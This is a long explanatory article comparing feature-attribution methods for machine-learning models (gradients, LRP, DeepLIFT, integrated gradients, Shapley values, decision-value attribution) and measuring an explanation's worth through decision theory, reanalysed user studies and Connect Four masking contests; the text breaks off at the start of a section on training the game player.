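# Comparing feature-attribution methods by how much they reveal for a decision

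## What does a feature attribution say, and why is it hard to tell a good one from a bad one?

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The features may be pixels, words, answers on a loan form or pieces on a game board. The scores form a saliency map when they are drawn over an image or a board. Developers use attributions to look for faults in a model, and a product can show them to users as the reasons for a recommendation.

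Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. One way to choose among methods is to compare how well the features they pick out help a person or a program make a better decision, diagnose the model or predict what it will do. How far such a comparison can be trusted depends partly on how the methods produce their scores.

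Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant 10 points, adds 2 for every year in the current job and subtracts 3 for every missed payment. An applicant with 8 years and 4 missed payments gets 14. The average applicant, with 5 years and 1 missed payment, gets 17. Relative to that average, the job contributes 2 × (8 − 5) = +6 and the missed payments contribute −3 × (4 − 1) = −9. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive this attribution for any linear model with independent features. Relative to a blank form, with zero years and zero missed payments, the job contributes +16 and the missed payments −12, so the job now has the larger effect. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because they compare the applicant with different baselines.

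In both versions, the scores sum to the model's output minus its output at a reference input (the average applicant or the blank form). Many methods have this property, called additive completeness, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features.

### Gradients

A linear model has one weight per feature. A neural network does not, and the simplest substitute is the gradient: how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. For an image classifier with a score $S_c$ for each class $c$, the map is

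$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

It costs a single backward pass through the network. Its weakness is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that outputs 1 as soon as either of two inputs is 1. One way to write it is

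$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

When both inputs are 1, the output has saturated, so a small change to either input doesn't affect it and both gradients are zero. Setting one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other is enough on its own. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the result is still zero. This variant also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value is 0, so if black is represented as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

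Gradient maps of photographs also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient of one pixel between two images that a person could not tell apart and found that it fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

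SmoothGrad's maps were clearest with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and averaging over more than 50 noisy copies changed them little. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. SmoothGrad therefore correctly describes a slightly different function. This no longer holds if the software averages absolute values, as it may often do for display.

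### Rules for passing the score backward

Another family of methods passes a signal back from the output through the layers, using rules that depart from ordinary calculus. The rules differ mostly in how they treat the ReLU, a standard network unit that leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation, which *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced, also blocks any signal that is itself negative. The resulting maps are sharper, but they are no longer true gradients and can miss features that lower the output.

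Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to share out. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If a neuron holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. With $x_i$ for an input's activation, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from $i$ to $j$ and $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

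$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

LRP's widely used ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by values near zero. With this rule, LRP reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network without bias terms, even though the two methods look different.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives a mathematical basis for rules of this kind. The method starts from a root point, an input close to the real one at which the score is zero. For a picture of a building, this might be the same picture with the building blurred out. The gradient at the root point, times the difference between the picture and the root point, approximates what each pixel contributes. Finding the nearest root point of a whole network is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition makes one such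 approximation per neuron and passes the results down through the network. The resulting rules are much like those of LRP, with particular settings that researchers had previously chosen by rule of thumb.

DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, uses differences from a reference input instead of tiny changes. It computes a multiplier for each unit, which under the Rescale rule is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It then combines the multipliers across layers in the same way the chain rule combines derivatives. In the saturated network above, with a reference of (0, 0), the quantity inside the max falls from 1 to −1 while the max itself falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and each input gets a score of 1/2, where the gradient gave zero. However, for the minimum of two inputs, Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller one. An alternative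 rule, RevealCancel, is meant to address this by handling positive and negative contributions separately.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises a different objection to LRP and DeepLIFT, which is that they may score features differently in two networks that compute exactly the same function but are wired differently. Training can produce either wiring by chance, so part of the attribution may reflect which one it happened to produce.

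### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around saturation by adding up gradients on the way to the input. Their method draws a straight line from a reference input $x'$, for instance a black image, to the actual input $x$, and integrates:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the saturated network has slope 1 in each input for the first half and slope 0 for the rest, so each input again gets an attribution of 1/2. Additive completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

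The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only method that satisfies their axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. It also gives four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a stated class of methods. Someone who doubts the axioms, or wants a method from outside the class, need not accept this argument.

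### Shapley values

Shapley-based methods borrow from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players. A characteristic function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of a feature is its average marginal contribution to $v$ over all orders in which features can arrive. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, write it, for $d$ features in a set $D$, as

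$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The binomial term averages over all sets of the same size, and the factor $1/d$ then averages over the sizes. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) omits this factor in one place, which would make the scores add up to $d$ times the right total, but the formula it uses for computation is correct.

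Exact computation needs the value of $v$ on all $2^d$ sets, which is hopeless beyond about 20 features. Sampling draws random orders and averages the contributions. Wäldchen and colleagues, who study the board game Connect Four, used about 26,500 samples to keep the error of a score within 0.01 with 99% probability. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression. It evaluates $v$ on many sets and fits a linear model with one coefficient per feature, giving each set the weight

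$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a set of one feature weighs seventy times as much as a set of five. When the linear model is fitted over every possible set, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, fits a similar linear model with weights chosen by judgement, and its coefficients are generally not the Shapley values. DeepSHAP is faster than either but works only on neural networks. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as the average of DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs, which approximates the Shapley values.

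Shapley values and integrated gradients can attribute the same output differently. For example, when a function returns the minimum of two inputs, and the inputs are (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

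### Identical scores, different uses

Even exact Shapley values may reveal little about what a feature is useful for, as two models with three features each show. In the both-needed model, $v = 1$ only if features 1 and 2 are both known. In the either-suffices model, $v = 1$ if at least one of them is known. Feature 3 has no effect in either model. Feature 1's score is calculated as follows.

| Features already known | Weight | Gain from feature 1, both needed | Gain from feature 1, either suffices |
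|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In both models, features 1 and 2 play the same part and feature 3 never adds anything, so both models get the attribution (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose a player has to act after seeing only feature 1. That feature doesn't help in the both-needed model, but it is enough in the either-suffices model, where a second feature would add nothing. The scores correctly rank features 1 and 2 above feature 3, but they don't show whether either of those two is useful without the other.

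The two models receive the same Shapley values because they are duals of each other. Il Idrissi and colleagues define the dual of a game as the one in which a set is worth whatever the full group would lose without it, $w(A) = v(D) - v(D\setminus A)$. Adding features to the empty set in one model therefore raises the value by as much as removing them from the full set lowers it in the other. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features, and reversing every order leaves the same collection of orders, so a game and its dual always receive the same scores.

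Other methods do no better on these two models. With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also give (1/2, 1/2, 0) to both models if the both-needed model is the network $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The plain gradient distinguishes the models, since it is (1, 1, 0) for both-needed and (0, 0, 0) for either-suffices, but it gives the two useful features of the either-suffices model the same score as the useless one.

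### What it means to remove a feature

The definition of $v(S)$ does not specify how to leave a feature out. Most networks need a number in every input slot, so software has to supply a replacement value, which many papers call the baseline. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) list the main options for Shapley values. Using a fixed value such as zero or the mean takes little computation, but the scores depend heavily on which value is used. Software can also draw replacement values from the data, either ignoring the features it has kept or conditioning on them so that the replacements fit. Some variants take the replacement values from examples on which the model gives a chosen output.

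Each option has its own problem. Suppose the bank's form also asked for age. If we keep an applicant's 30 years in the job but draw an age at random, the model may have to score a 19-year-old with 30 years of service. An altered input like this, unlike anything in the training data, is called an off-manifold input. The model's output on it is unreliable because training doesn't constrain it. As Wäldchen and colleagues stress, two models can agree on every realistic input but behave quite differently off the manifold, and their attributions will then differ too. Integrated gradients have the same problem, because the images halfway between black and a photograph may not resemble anything the network was trained on.

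Conditional draws keep the inputs realistic if one can estimate the conditional distribution, which is hard with many features. They can also give credit to a feature the model ignores. Il Idrissi and colleagues work through a model that adds features 1 and 2 and ignores feature 3, where features 1 and 3 have correlation ρ. When Shapley values divide up the variance of the output, feature 3 gets a share of ρ²/4, about a fifth at a correlation of 0.9. Feature 3 carries information about the output but plays no part in computing it, so whether this share is a mistake depends on which of the two the attribution is meant to show. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the correlations for nearly all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this tests the model on cases that never occur.

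Il Idrissi and colleagues consider this choice the most important in the design of an attribution, because no way of dividing credit can correct for a badly chosen $v$. The example of the 19-year-old is a good argument for their view. Another option is to train the model on partial inputs, with some features hidden at random, so that it learns to respond to missing information. Wäldchen and colleagues do this for Connect Four. This requires training the model, so it isn't an option for people who must explain an existing one.

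### Testing without an answer key

Deletion and insertion tests check an attribution against the model. A deletion test removes features from the input, highest score first, and records the model's output after each step. If the scores are good, the output should fall early. An insertion test starts from a reference input, such as a heavily blurred copy of the original image, and restores features in the same order. Here, good scores should make the output rise early. The usual summary is the area under each output curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

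In the three-feature models, removing features 1, 2 and 3 in turn gives outputs of 1, 0, 0, 0 for the both-needed model and 1, 1, 0, 0 for the either-suffices model, with average heights of 0.25 and 0.5. Inserting them in the same order gives 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1, with averages of 0.5 and 0.75. This order is the best possible for both models, yet their scores differ, so a deletion or insertion score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other methods on the same model and input. Even then, the ranking of methods can depend on the replacement value.

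Both tests also run the model on altered inputs, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the output drops after a deletion, the method may have found an important feature, or the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a flawed model and from the side effects of altering the input.

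Attributions are hard to check because, for most predictions, nobody knows the correct one. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object, but a map can look clean even if the network relied on the background. Checking maps against boxes that people draw around objects has the same problem, because the surroundings can be part of the model's evidence, as a leaf may be for a butterfly. Requiring formal properties rules out fewer maps than one might hope. Montavon and colleagues note that a map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and a map that assigns it all to the first pixel both add up to the right total and contain no negative scores, though neither is useful. Researchers can sometimes create a case with a known answer, for instance by planting a telltale word in the training texts and confirming that the model has come to rely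 on it, but then they know the answer only for that word.

Without an answer key, evaluations rely on substitutes, which Sarpong and Commey, following Doshi-Velez and Kim, sort by who takes part. Application-grounded evaluation has experts perform real tasks, as when Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had professional fraud analysts review transactions with explanations on the screen. Human-grounded evaluation gives people without special training a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, and includes deletion and insertion tests as well as contests in which attribution methods select what a game-playing program may see. Wäldchen and colleagues grant that studies with people measure whether an explanation helps, which is what one wants to know. But such studies are expensive, and their results carry over poorly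 from one task to another. When an attribution map looks odd, they also cannot show whether the cause is the network's reasoning or the attribution method. An automated test can run thousands of times on the same model, but success in it may have little to do with whether an explanation is useful.

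## What makes information relevant to a decision, and how can its value be measured?

How useful an explanation is depends on what its reader has to decide. Decision theory measures this by representing the choice as a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a utility for each pair of action and state, and a prior, which gives the probability of each state before any further information arrives. The value of a piece of information, or signal, is the gain in expected utility from using it in the best possible way.

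Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this to explanations of machine-learning models. One of their examples is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy.

### A biopsy and two tests

Suppose a biopsy has a utility of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, while waiting has a utility of 0.5 either way. If the prior probability of disease is 0.3, the biopsy has an expected utility of 0.3, so the physician waits and gets 0.5. A biopsy becomes the better choice once the probability of disease exceeds 0.5. Physicians have long used such thresholds. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, which finds the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good.

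Test A comes back high a quarter of the time, and the probability of disease is then 0.8. Otherwise it comes back low, and the probability is about 0.133. The physician orders a biopsy after a high result and waits after a low one, which gives

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.575.$$

Test A is therefore worth 0.575 − 0.5 = 0.075, half the 0.15 that a perfect test would be worth.

Test B is equally likely to come back high or low, and the probability of disease is 0.45 after a high result and 0.15 after a low one. Disease is three times as likely after a high result, but the test has no value because the physician waits in both cases. *DECIDE-Lab*, a framework for choosing laboratory tests, gives the general condition that, before costs, a test has positive value only if at least one result changes the action that is best under the prior.

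Test B is also a noisier version of test A. Someone who knew only A's result could imitate B by reporting "high" 95% of the time after a high result and 35% of the time after a low one. A randomly degraded copy like this is called a garbling. A theorem of Blackwell's, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates, shows that a garbling is not worth more than the original in any decision problem. A garbling can still have some value, though. If the payoff from waiting were only 0.4, test B would be worth 0.025 and test A 0.1.

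These values assume that the physician uses each result optimally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may get less value from a signal because they misread it or give it too much or too little weight.

### Three values for an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman write $X$ for the features of a case, $\hat Y$ for the model's prediction and $Z$ for the explanation, which software computes from the other two. For any signal $V$, action $a$ and state $s$, they define

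$$R_V = \mathbb E_{v}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr], \qquad R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb E\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr].$$

$R_V$ is the expected utility of an ideal agent who sees $V$, knows exactly how likely each state is given $V$, and picks the best action. $R_\varnothing$ is the same agent's expected utility when it has only the prior. In the biopsy example, $R_\varnothing$ is 0.5 and $R_V$ for test A is 0.575. The framework uses these quantities to define three values.

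| Value | Formula | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | $R_X - R_\varnothing$ | Cases with known outcomes |
| Human-complementary | $R_X - R_H$ | Also people's decisions $H$ without the explanation |
| Behavioural | $B_{\text{with}} - B_{\text{without}}$ | An experiment with and without the explanation |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain over the prior by using the features perfectly. It depends only on the decision problem, so the explanation does not appear in its formula. If telling one case from another would hardly improve the decision, then no explanation of individual cases can improve it much.

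For the human-complementary value, $R_H$ is the score that the ideal agent could achieve after seeing only people's decisions, rather than the score that people achieve themselves. If a physician ordered biopsies for exactly the wrong patients, the ideal agent could reverse every decision and do perfectly, so $R_H$ would be high. The measure therefore counts all the information in the decisions, including information that people have used badly. When people have information that the model lacks, Guo, Ustun and Hullman add their decisions to the features before computing the upper limit.

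The behavioural value is the difference in average utility, $B$, between people who see the explanation and people who don't. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by following the prior. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard that as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants the prior might have helped as much.

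### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

The framework's main theoretical result is that

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z} = R_{X,\hat Y}.$$

An ideal agent who already has the features $X$ and the prediction $\hat Y$ gains nothing from the explanation $Z$. The software computes $Z$ from $X$ and $\hat Y$, so once those two are known, $Z$ is the same whatever the state. Seeing $Z$ therefore changes neither the agent's probabilities nor its best action. For the same reason, the prediction is of no use to an ideal agent who has all the model's inputs.

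This agent knows far more than any person, including the true probability of disease given the exact image in a radiograph. Anyone who shows people explanations therefore assumes that they don't use all the information in the features. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways this can happen. Some people in effect see a noisier version of the features, and an explanation can help them if it is easier to interpret than the features. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation can help them judge whether to trust the model's prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how features, predictions and outcomes are related benefits only if the explanation directly conveys something about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

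The result also requires the explanation to be the same in every state, given the features and the prediction. This condition can fail for attributions when the unknown state is the model itself. The both-needed and either-suffices models from the previous section both output 1 when features 1 and 2 are present. Suppose someone has to guess which of the two produced this output, at even odds, and a correct guess pays 1. The input and output don't help, but the two models have different gradients. Seeing the gradient identifies the model and raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 1, so it is worth 0.5 even to an ideal agent. The Shapley values are worth nothing here because they are identical for both models.

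### What an explanation conveys and what it helps people find

A heatmap over a radiograph could help in two ways. Its shape might itself be a sign of disease, or it might draw the physician's eye to a shadow on the lung. Guo, Ustun and Hullman split the theoretic value accordingly:

$$R_X - R_\varnothing = \underbrace{(R_Z - R_\varnothing)}_{\text{independent}} + \underbrace{(R_X - R_Z)}_{\text{contextual}}.$$

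The independent part is what the ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone. Contests measure something close to this when they show a Connect Four network only the pieces that an attribution method selects. The contextual part is the remaining value in the features, which the explanation could help people find. The human-complementary value splits the same way, with people's decisions added to the explanation.

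The contextual value is what remains after subtracting an explanation's independent value from the theoretic value. A blank page has an independent value of zero, so its contextual value equals the whole theoretic value. A large contextual value shows that the features hold much more information than the explanation provides on its own, but it is not evidence that the explanation will help anyone find that information.

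Guo, Ustun and Hullman used hospital records with chest radiographs and the biopsy payoffs above. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests. Perfect use of the features was worth about 0.12, roughly 25% of what the prior alone gives. They then trained a model to predict the disease from the images and compared four explanations of its predictions. Two were attributions, from LIME and from SHAP (software that estimates Shapley values), and two were examples, the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with a different one. Each kind of example was worth more on its own than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations were worth far less than 0.12.

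No physician saw these explanations. The researchers inferred human decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports. The human-complementary value was again about 0.12, which implies that the inferred decisions contained almost no useful information for this choice. This may be due more to the rule than to the radiologists, who were not deciding about a biopsy when they wrote the reports.

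### Two experiments reanalysed

Data on what people do with explanations come from two older experiments. In the first, reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), crowd workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each, and half the reviews were fake. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, while a linear classifier was right on 87% of the reviews. Workers who saw the classifier's prediction reached 61.9%, and those who also saw a heatmap over the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier reached 72.5%. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman call these LIME heatmaps in their main text, but their appendix and Lai and Tan's description both refer to the classifier's weights.)

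In the reanalysis, the heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with showing the verdict alone, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.13. Showing two similar reviews from the training data raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). A heatmap over randomly chosen words raised it by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

Random highlights can't show which words mattered to the classifier. They probably helped because they made workers follow its predictions more often, and a worker who always followed them would have been right 87% of the time. Lai and Tan found that workers agreed with the classifier on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and on 78.7% with real ones, a statistically significant difference, so the choice of words seems to matter. Without the random heatmap for comparison, the whole 0.10 gain in accuracy would have seemed to come from the attribution, but by the point estimates the choice of words accounts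 for only 0.03 of it, and the intervals overlap.

Workers had much to gain from explanations in this task. The decisions they made without one contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value, while the real heatmaps and the examples each conveyed 40–50% of it on their own.

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The comparison group saw a classifier's recommendation and its confidence. The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews. On beer reviews, the comparison group was right 89% of the time, and people who also saw the words that LIME scored highest for the predicted label were right 88% of the time.

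The reanalysis covers four kinds of highlighting on each set of reviews: words for the predicted label, words for both labels, a version that switched between these based on the classifier's confidence, and phrases picked by an expert. All eight estimated effects on accuracy lay between −0.02 and 0.01. The clearest effect was in beer reviews, where highlighting words for both labels lowered accuracy by 0.02 (interval 0.01 to 0.03). On book reviews, highlights for the predicted label conveyed about half of the theoretic value by themselves. No other highlights added noticeably to the information already in people's own decisions.

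Guo, Ustun and Hullman go too far when they conclude that their framework would have predicted the lack of benefit before anyone ran the study. The low figures measure only what the highlights convey on their own, and heatmaps of randomly chosen words still raised accuracy in the hotel task. The explanations of the chest radiographs also added little to the human decisions, but in that case the researchers took the large theoretic value as a sign that explanations might help. A simpler reason to expect little from the highlights is that people who saw the classifier's confidence already did better than the classifier.

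In a third case, the researchers simulated an audit. Qwen3-14B, a language model, stood in for a human auditor and judged whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal agent could use. But the simulated auditor made poor use of it, and its accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five.

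### Choosing utilities and grouping cases

Every value above depends on the utilities, and changing them can reverse a ranking. Suppose test C gives a probability of disease of 0.6 half the time and rules the disease out the other half. When waiting has a utility of 0.5, test C is worth 0.05, less than test A's 0.075. If waiting has a utility of only 0.1, because the untreated disease is dangerous, the physician orders a biopsy after either result of test A, so test A is worth nothing. Test C is still worth 0.05.

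Such disagreements are realistic, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. They suggest comparing signals at every switching threshold between 0 and 1 when people cannot agree on the utilities. If there are two possible states, a signal worth at least as much as another at every threshold is worth at least as much in every decision problem. Tests A and C show that sometimes neither signal meets this condition. The researchers also propose a single worst-case figure, the lowest value over all thresholds, but it is less informative. It is zero for any signal that never brings certainty, because no result changes the action at a threshold close enough to 0 or 1.

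The calculation also needs the probability of each state given each signal, which is hard to estimate for images and text. No two radiographs are identical, so each occurs only once in the data. A naive estimate then assigns probability 1 to the outcome recorded with each image, and the ideal agent appears to make perfect decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by grouping similar cases into clusters and estimating the probabilities within each cluster. They choose the grouping with the highest value for which performance on held-out data drops by less than a small tolerance (0.01 for the radiographs).

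Coarsening weakens the claim that $R_X$ is an upper limit, because $R_X$ then measures the value of knowing which cluster a case belongs to, and a person who sees the full image may know more than that. The researchers therefore recommend showing participants the coarsened cases, but participants in both older experiments had read the full reviews. The explanations are clustered too, so LIME and SHAP may have scored low on the radiographs partly because clustering removed detail from their maps.

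### Crediting individual features

The values discussed so far are for whole signals, and dividing them among features is not straightforward. For example, if the state is whether two fair coins match, seeing only one coin has no value, but seeing both reveals the state. An ordinary attribution doesn't solve this problem because it divides up the model's output, and a feature with a large effect on the output may have no effect on the decision.

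Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three features that are either 0 or 1. A system acts when its score

$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. Feature 3 gets the most credit but never affects the decision. It raises the score only if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and in that case the score has already reached 1. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead corrects the error. But the decision follows the either-suffices model, so its scores are the same as those of the both-needed model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to list the smallest sets of features whose removal would change the decision. In the either-suffices model the only such set is features 1 and 2 together, while in the both-needed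 model removing either feature is enough.

Another approach, ILIV-SHAP, uses Shapley values to divide up the value that a model adds to what people already know (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*). In an experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Two of the six features had meaningless labels, so the model could use them but people could not interpret them. The model's prediction alone reduced people's error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding ordinary SHAP scores made almost no difference (5.88). Highlighting the features where the model had most to add, alongside the SHAP scores, increased the reduction to 6.94. With a model of similar accuracy that lacked the two disguised features, the reduction with highlights was 5.31. The researchers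 designed the task so that the first model would have information that people lacked, and they present the study as a proof of concept. The method requires a record of people's unaided decisions.

Decision-Value Attribution (DVA), which Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, introduced, is meant for automated systems that make a forecast and then choose the best action for it. Its characteristic function is

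$$v(S) = U\bigl(g(\hat y_S)\bigr) - U\bigl(g(\hat y_\varnothing)\bigr),$$

where $\hat y_S$ is the forecast when only the features in $S$ are known, $g$ picks the best action for that forecast, and $U$ is the utility of the action. The DVA scores are the Shapley values of this function. A feature that moves the forecast but never changes the action gets a score of zero.

Suppose the bank from the previous section lends to anyone with at least 15 points. The average applicant, with 17 points, would get a loan. The applicant with 14 points is refused, since the job adds 6 to the average but the missed payments take away 9. If the bank doesn't know about the missed payments, it lends whether or not it knows about the job (23 points or 17). If it does know about them, it refuses either way (14 points or 8). DVA therefore gives the job a score of zero and attributes the refusal entirely to the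 missed payments. Their score is +1 if the refusal saves the bank a loss of 1, and −1 if the applicant would have repaid and the bank misses out on a profit of 1.

Scores can be negative because a fixed system acts on its forecast even when the forecast is misleading. An ideal agent can ignore a signal, so information never makes it worse off on average. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues use negative scores for diagnosis by computing two versions. Post-DVA evaluates actions by what actually happened, while pre-DVA evaluates them as if the model's full forecast were true. A feature with a positive pre-DVA score and a negative post-DVA score looks helpful according to the model's forecast but makes the decision worse.

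They tested DVA on a system that stations ambulances in Manhattan according to forecast demand. With three stations and a coverage radius of 2 km, the system chose the same three places almost regardless of which features it had, although about 29% of demand remained uncovered. The features were as useless for this decision as test B was for the biopsy. With a radius of 1 km, the features often changed the choice.

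The other system schedules a battery's charging from forecasts of electricity prices. The researchers trained 25 versions of the forecasting model and looked for features that consistently lowered profit over a validation year. They found one in 23 versions, and in 22 of these they chose to mask mean wind speed. Masking the chosen feature, by replacing it with background values, raised profit on 101 later days in 21 of the 23 versions, by an average of $1.63 per megawatt-hour (interval 1.06 to 2.24). It also earned $1.10 more than masking a feature chosen by SAGE, a Shapley method that identifies features that hurt the forecast's accuracy, even though SAGE's choice led to more accurate forecasts. These results support judging features by their effect on the decision, but the 23 versions are far from independent tests because they all learned from the same data and nearly all had the same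 feature masked.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also ran an insertion test that tracked decision value instead of the model's output. DVA scored 0.63 against 0.48 for SHAP on the battery and 0.80 against 0.66 on the ambulances. The test favours DVA because it measures the same quantity that DVA divides up. On the battery, ranking features by the loss from removing each one alone did nearly as well, at 0.60.

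DVA fills in missing features with values from other cases, so it still has the problem of replacement values. Exact scores for eight features also require solving the optimisation problem 256 times per case, although sampling can reduce this number. Like other Shapley values, the scores don't show which two or three features would be enough for someone who can see only that many.

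## What happens when attribution methods play against each other?

To compare how much attribution methods help with a decision, researchers need a task with a clear outcome that a program can repeat thousands of times. Wäldchen and colleagues chose Connect Four, in which two sides take turns dropping pieces of their own colour into a board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. In their version, each side is a team of two. The masker sees the whole board and reveals the colours of up to half the pieces. The player, a neural network, sees only those colours and chooses a column.

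Both teams use the same network as their player, so over many games any difference in results must come from the maskers, which are the attribution methods being compared. The player's view has to be restricted because an explanation can't help an ideal agent that already sees everything.

### Why Connect Four

Software that hides part of a photograph has to fill the gap with something, but in Connect Four it can hide a piece's colour and still show that the field is occupied. A move is legal whenever the column has room, so a player who doesn't know the colours can still tell which moves are allowed. The same would be true of Go and Hex, but not of chess or checkers, where legal moves depend on the colour and type of the pieces.

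Neighbouring Connect Four pieces also reveal much less about each other than neighbouring pixels do. A network can often fill in randomly deleted pixels from their surroundings, so deleting them often removes little information. A random arrangement of pieces, with equal numbers of each colour, can still be a real position, while random pixels almost never form a real photograph.

The network receives the board as three binary grids, one each for red pieces, blue pieces and free fields. To hide a piece's colour, the software sets its entry in that colour's grid to zero.

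| Field | Red grid | Blue grid | Free grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Free | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Piece of hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A field with three zeros can only be an occupied field of unknown colour. If the network has learned what this pattern means, the missing colour needs no replacement value.

### Training the player

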